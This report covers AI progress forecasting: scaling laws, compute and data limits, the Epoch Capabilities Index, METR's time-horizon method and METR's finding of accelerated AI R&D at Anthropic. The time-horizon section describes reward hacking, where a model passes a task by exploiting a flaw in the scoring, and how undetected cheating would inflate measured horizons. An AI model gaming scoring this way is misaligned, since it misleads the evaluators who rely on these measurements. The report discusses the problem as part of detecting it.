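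Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. The Transformer has a steeper scaling law than the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, so its advantage grows with compute. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) for an old network and as C^(−0.15) for a new one, and the two are equally good at one unit of compute. To match the old network at C units, the new one needs only C^(2/3), so it uses C^(1/3) times less compute. The saving is 10-fold at a thousand units and 100-fold at a million. With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers.

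This makes the contributions of compute and efficiency harder to separate. If an invention saves more at larger scales, part of the yearly gain in efficiency exists only because developers kept scaling up. When compute grows more slowly, those gains slow too, even if researchers are as inventive as before. The result also qualifies Hestness and colleagues' finding that better designs lower the line without making it steeper. Most innovations work that way, but the most important one in this period apparently made the line steeper.

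Better data has also contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its own training data. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

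The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range. The modest gain from model designs is also consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small models have gained little from new algorithms.

GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as these experiments. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text without forgetting the good text. Model design may matter more, because many inventions keep a large training run from failing or running out of memory. Experiments with small models can't measure the value of making a larger run possible.

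### Money, chips and power

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that training compute can't keep growing at its present pace past the end of the decade. The table gives his estimates for the computer systems used for the largest training runs. The operation counts in the last column are based on an assumed run length of about three and a half months.

| Year | Chips | Cost to build | Operations in one run |
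|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | – | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | – | $770 billion | – |

Nesov splits the 3.55-fold annual growth in the speed of these systems into a 2.35-fold rise in spending and a rise of 1.4-fold or a little more in the compute each dollar buys. He considers the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 system out of reach unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending levels off, compute grows only about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

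The estimates have held up reasonably well so far. Nesov estimated that the 2026 system would equal about 1.1 million H100s, and the largest system in Epoch AI's data in May 2026 equaled 760,000. But those figures describe what developers could use for one training run, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that many models use far less.

A commenter on the post projects compute growth from chips instead of spending. In this view, chip production could keep growing 1.3-fold a year and each chip's performance 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Competition could also reduce chip designers' profit margins, but Nesov calculates that this would save at most 2.8 years, because a margin can disappear only once.

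Power may run short before money does. In the Epoch AI study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined power, chip manufacturing, data and the delays inside very large computer systems. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. That is four times Nesov's figure for 2028, so the two analyses agree fairly well until then, but they disagree about whether anyone will pay for the next increase in compute.

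### Running out of text

Data limits depend on how developers build their models. Many now use a mixture-of-experts design, which saves compute by activating only a fraction of the parameters for each token but needs more text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model with one in 32 parameters active would do best with about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

Under the 6 × N × D rule, with N now counting only active parameters and D equal to 240 × N, a run of 4 × 10^27 operations needs about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by early 2025 contained 36 to 40 trillion. In an earlier experiment, repeating text up to five times was nearly as good as having new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would give half of the 400 trillion needed. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations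 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over a collection of 100 trillion.

For a run of 10^26 operations, the same formula gives about 63 trillion tokens, less than two passes over 40 trillion. By this measure, most of the 2026 Claude models would have had enough text. They may still have used more than the formula recommends. Patel and Han say that developers train some leading models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio to make them cheaper to run.

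If developers do run out of human-written text, the consequences could be serious, because better data was the larger source of efficiency gains in Patel and Han's experiments. Selecting from a fixed stock of text can help only so much. Developers already use synthetic data, which is text generated by models, but Patel and Han did not test how well it replaces human writing.

### Whether efficiency can make up for slower compute growth

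Nesov also assumed, in forecasting a long slowdown, that reinforcement learning might not help much. In early 2025 he saw no public evidence that it created new abilities rather than bringing out those the base model already had. He cited experiments in which the base model outperformed the version with extra training when given enough attempts at each problem. OpenAI's later breakthrough in mathematics partly supports him, because it came with a better base model. But o1 and o3 were far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss, so a slowdown in pretraining need not slow AI progress equally.

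Faster gains in efficiency could also keep pretraining on its present course. In the illustration, reducible loss falls by a third a year. If compute growth drops to 1.4-fold a year, reducible loss falls by 19% a year if efficiency still improves threefold, and by 14% with Patel and Han's 1.9-fold gain. But if research also goes twice as fast, two years of threefold gains fit into one, so efficiency improves ninefold a year and reducible loss falls by 32%, almost as fast as before.

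A doubling of this kind may already be under way at Anthropic. METR investigated the company in 2026 and found that AI capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The finding covers all progress in capabilities, not just pretraining, where OpenAI credits automation with only a small part of the progress.

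Human and AI researchers also need compute for experiments. In another reply to Nesov's post, a commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if compute and hiring stopped growing, the pace of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. By the same reasoning, a slowdown in compute by 2029 would not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

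## From loss to abilities: benchmark scores and capability indexes

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still has to find out what the model will be able to do. One reason is reinforcement learning, which made o3 more capable than GPT-4.5 even though o3 had a higher loss. Even among models that have only been pretrained, test scores are harder to predict from loss than loss is from compute.

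### Two forecasts for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss to their losses. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

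The second forecast was of an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, each asking for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are constants. Suppose the average is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%, and k is 0.2. A thousand times as much compute divides the average by 4, to 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises to 61%.

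This forecast was also accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. A problem that a small model never solves has no measurable pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI sorted the other 149 problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third-easiest. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

So the method worked only for problems that small models could already solve occasionally. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had scored worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 got a nearly perfect score.

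### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Across the smaller versions of GPT-3, accuracy stayed near zero as compute grew by several factors of ten. It then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in a version with 13 billion parameters. Anyone extending the earlier scores would have missed this rise.

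Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the test gives credit only if every token is correct, and errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance of getting one token right, raised to the power 20.

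| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of 20 | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 19.98 | 98% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the score with partial credit rises from 18 to 19.8 out of 20, while the all-or-nothing score rises from 12% to 82%. The model has improved gradually, but all-or-nothing scoring makes it look as if it has gained a new ability.

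When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were scored by exact match or multiple choice. Neither scoring rule gives partial credit.

Wei and colleagues had themselves found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. The two sides therefore differ mainly over which score matters. Partial credit is often irrelevant, because one wrong token can stop a program from running and one false step invalidates a proof. For users, the jump from 12% to 82% is real even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

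A forecaster can still use the gradual measure. If per-token accuracy rises predictably in small models, raising it to the power 20 gives a forecast of the all-or-nothing score before that score starts to rise. This requires the errors to be roughly independent, which they often aren't, because a model that misunderstands a question may get many tokens wrong at once.

Some jumps in benchmark scores remain when answers are scored continuously rather than as right or wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same pretraining loss. On some tests, including MMLU, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below about 2.2, then climbed. The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous scores. Someone who had seen only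 models with losses above 2.2 would not have known where the climb would start.

### How often scores follow a simple law

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing results and found that performance on a task followed a simple trend that a forecaster could extend in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance was erratic, reversed direction, got worse with scale or suddenly improved. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could also change the trend completely.

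Much of the difficulty in forecasting benchmark scores from loss comes from multiple-choice tests, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and each wrong option 0.10, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.30 but one of the wrong options 0.35. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.20 nats instead of 1.61, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

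More recent results are somewhat more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first. It finds that if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law on several popular benchmarks. This is essentially the formula OpenAI used for HumanEval. The direct fit forecast accuracy better than predicting loss and then converting it into a score, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. The largest models tested had 17 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

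Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the jumps in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Small models briefly trained on examples of a task start to succeed at it at a smaller scale than they otherwise would. The researchers measured how far this starting point moved as they added examples, and used that to estimate where it would be with none. In the best case, they could predict a jump that took up to four times as much compute as the models they tested. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, that is about ten months' warning.

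### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Individual benchmarks also make poor long-term records because they saturate. A test that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams in which different students answer different questions.

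The model gives every AI system a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score, as a share of the maximum, is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Rearranging gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D), where s/(1 − s) is the odds of success. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises in a straight line with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores.

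A capability index can compare systems that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. System A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. System B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, which puts its capability 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units harder than the easy one. If system C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, it must be 4 units more capable than A. This comparison depends entirely on B's two scores and on the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same thing.

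According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the ECI draws on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example because testers gave it different amounts of time to think, Epoch AI uses the highest. The ECI therefore reflects what a model can do at its best settings, not what a typical user gets.

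*Messier* (2026), an independent collection of results from AI agents, fitted a simpler formula in which every task has the same slope. Its ranking of 74 models broadly matched the ECI's, although the two used different mixes of benchmarks.

### What a straight line on the index means

The formula's predictions stay the same if the analyst adds 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes, so someone has to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If it had picked 0 and 100, every yearly gain would be five times as large. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one that scores 150. But the ratio of two yearly gains is the same under any choice of anchors, so it makes sense to say that progress has become twice as fast.

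A steady rise on the index means that the odds of success on each benchmark multiply by a constant factor every year. The ECI trend is therefore close to log-linear, even though its axis is not logarithmic. Suppose ten points multiply the odds on one test fivefold. A model with odds of 1 to 5 scores 17%, and each further ten points raises the score, first to 50%, then to 83%, then to 96%. The score on this benchmark follows a sigmoid, while the index can continue in a straight line as long as people keep writing harder tests.

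An index built only on saturated tests can't measure much. By the same arithmetic, the next ten points would raise the score from 96% to 99%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. In 2026, for example, early cybersecurity comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview relied on several benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Newer tests of writing exploits, which are attacks on software flaws, then revealed a large gap between the two models.

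The straightness of the line also depends on the assumed S-shape, since a different curve could bend the line without changing the order of the models. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to anything outside it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that leaving the scale free in this way lets the ECI combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

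The top score has risen faster since late 2024, when reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, first appeared. Among models without that ability, Epoch AI records a rise from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or 9.5 points a year. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, a reasoning model, the pace was about 18 points a year. The interval around GPT-4o's score is more than six points wide, nearly as wide as the gain from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

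In its April 2026 test for acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to this history, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It judged them mainly by their forecasts up to six months ahead. The best forecasts came from using two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In that fit, reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine the growth rate.

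They found the same split in METR's time horizon and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not targeted these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Developers can train directly on such tasks, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

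### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is further evidence of a steeper slope (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 5, 2026). Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees.

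The assessment's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests link it to the public index, so their scores aren't directly comparable. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

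METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make its later progress look too fast, or Anthropic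 may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, that share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its former level. METR thinks these other causes mattered more in late 2025.

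Employees' estimates are much higher. Users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff had reported about half that a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so the company speeds up far less.

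Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster.

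METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's index favors tasks with checkable answers, and the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. But some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes risen less than models' practical effects.

### A single jump or a steeper line

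Anthropic estimated that its models' scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It placed Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7, released soon after, was only 1.0 point above the line.

These results could mean that one unusually good model arrived while the underlying pace stayed the same. In a year that includes such a jump, the index would rise by the usual 13.6 points plus 5.8 for the jump, a total of 19.4, or 1.4 times the usual amount. A fitted line can show a larger ratio, depending on when in the year the jump falls. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is little help in judging how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

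A one-time jump could have several causes. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic used more compute for pretraining, in which case the faster pace might be temporary. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that the score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its competitors. Models might also have acquired general skills in planning and correcting mistakes, which would help on many agent benchmarks at once and could keep producing gains.

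The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump, later models should have improved at the old rate from its higher level. Mowshowitz observes that a single jump could explain the public models alone, but not the public and internal models together. Three models over about four months are still a short record, and METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration.

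Google DeepMind reported a different experience in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company credited more compute and organizational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Each developer uses its own index and benchmarks, so the reports could all be accurate, and AI may have sped up research at one company earlier than at another.

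### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

A single overall score can also hide differences between models in particular subjects. Lee breaks the ECI down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167, so a buyer who chose a model for programming by overall score alone would have picked the weaker of the two.

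In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met that standard. The two models at the top of the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly level on that index, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch AI's tasks and Astra 65%.

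The ECI's formula gives two models with the same capability the same expected score on any given test. A gap of 17 percentage points is hard to reconcile with that unless the tasks require skills that the index hardly measures. Epoch AI's graders found weaknesses of this kind in research work, where the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to identify the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans. Few benchmarks test such judgment because software can't easily grade it. On a more routine task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models matched a contractor.

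One organization's tasks are a small sample, and a different selection can reverse the ranking of two models. GDPx, a benchmark from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, but finds Astra poor at software engineering.

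## METR's time horizon: how the line is measured

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit than the Epoch Capabilities Index does. An AI with a two-hour horizon should have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

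METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that its money comes mainly from private philanthropies and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. Investors study its chart closely and AI companies compete for the highest score, so developers have a reason to make their models especially good at the kind of task METR tests.

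### Timing people, then testing AIs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon in March 2025. METR has since revised the tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 of them. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

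METR hires professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid time this way, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure.

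Next, an AI attempts each task six times. It works through a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and lets it take many steps, up to a limit on time and text. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first test scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks so that a capable model doesn't fail for trivial reasons.

Staff then check the successful runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

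### The curve and its crossing points

For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log2(t).

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the AI's chance of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The formula has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

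The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The odds are then even, the left side is zero, and

t50 = 2^(α/β).

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1. Since ln 4 is 1.386,

t80 = 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

The table works through an invented AI with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6.

| Human time | log2(t) | α − β·log2(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
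| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 34 hours | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

Its 50% horizon is 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes, a fifth as long.

The example also shows why METR has to look for cheating. If this AI passed another 27% of runs on the 8.5-hour tasks by cheating and nobody noticed, its success rate there would appear as 50% instead of 23%. The fitted horizon would rise well above two hours even though the AI was no better at the tasks.

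A 50% success rate can come from an AI that has an even chance on every task, or from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. GPT-5, whose time horizon METR first estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, was in between. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

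The last step is a linear regression of log horizon on release date:

log2(t50) = a + D/T,

where D is the release date in days, a is a constant and T is the doubling time. A slope of 0.0076 doublings a day, for example, means one doubling every 131 days. METR uses this line to describe progress at the frontier, so a model that is far behind the best when it comes out hardly matters. Release dates play no part in the earlier steps. The method would work just as well if horizons had stayed flat, so the exponential trend is a finding about AI and not a product of the formula.

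### Seven months, then about four

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted their data much better than a hyperbola or a straight line on an ordinary axis.

With Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 of the others, usually because the instructions had been confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not among them, so the new long-run trend still uses their old estimates. The table gives the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

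| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time depends far more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. A doubling time quoted without the years it covers could mean growth of less than fourfold or of 17-fold a year. A single straight line through all the data fits slightly less well than it did with the original tasks.

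The new tasks made growth since 2023 look faster because they lowered the horizons at the start of that period and raised them at the end. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

The old and new estimates of the doubling time should have been closer, given how many tasks they share. The new estimate of 131 days lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval is meant for a completely fresh set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set carried over from the old one, some with changes.

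METR changed its testing software at the same time and measured the effect separately. On the original tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Much of this is probably chance, because scores on individual tasks showed few systematic differences. Even so, a difference of a third between two models' horizons is weak evidence that one is more capable.

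### Running out of hard tasks

The 2026 models made the upper end of the scale hard to measure. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI solves and harder ones that it doesn't. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the rest are estimates.

The added tasks helped for a while, lowering the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 21 hours to 12. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The table uses Lee's rounded horizons.

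| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The final entry in the last column is too uncertain to be much evidence for the steady acceleration the column seems to show. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months; if it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be about six weeks. Lee points out that nobody could tell from such a result whether progress had sped up.

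The same uncertainty has much less effect on the trend over a longer period. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours or 66 hours, the doubling time would be 5.6 or 3.5 months, respectively. The slope since 2023 is therefore known to within a factor of two, even though the horizon for Opus 4.6 is uncertain by a factor of 13.

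On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least around 16 hours. METR published the result with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A higher score on this set could therefore show that a model was better than its predecessors, but not how much better.

### What errors in the human times can change

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it often comes from a few people or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving them out makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual testers differ,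 the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Yet the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This is because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic chart is too low by the same distance, and the slope of the line doesn't change.

The slope is wrong only if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose that METR's times for five-minute tasks are correct but that its ten-hour tasks really take five hours. Going from five minutes to ten hours is 6.9 doublings, but the real increase would be only 5.9. A measured doubling time of 131 days should then be 153 days. So few long tasks have been timed on people that an error of this size is quite possible.

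The error could also go the other way. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who finish sooner than the others would. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026. Using METR's results for 26 AIs, they estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which AIs had solved it, then looked at how difficulty changes with human time.

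The difficulty of a task for an AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose difficulty rises by 1 unit as task length goes from 30 seconds to 2 minutes, by 0.2 units from 2 to 30 minutes, and by 1 unit from 30 minutes to 2 hours. An AI with a 2-minute horizon needs to improve by only 0.2 units to reach 30 minutes, a 15-fold rise in its horizon. Improving by another 0.2 units would take it only to about 40 minutes.

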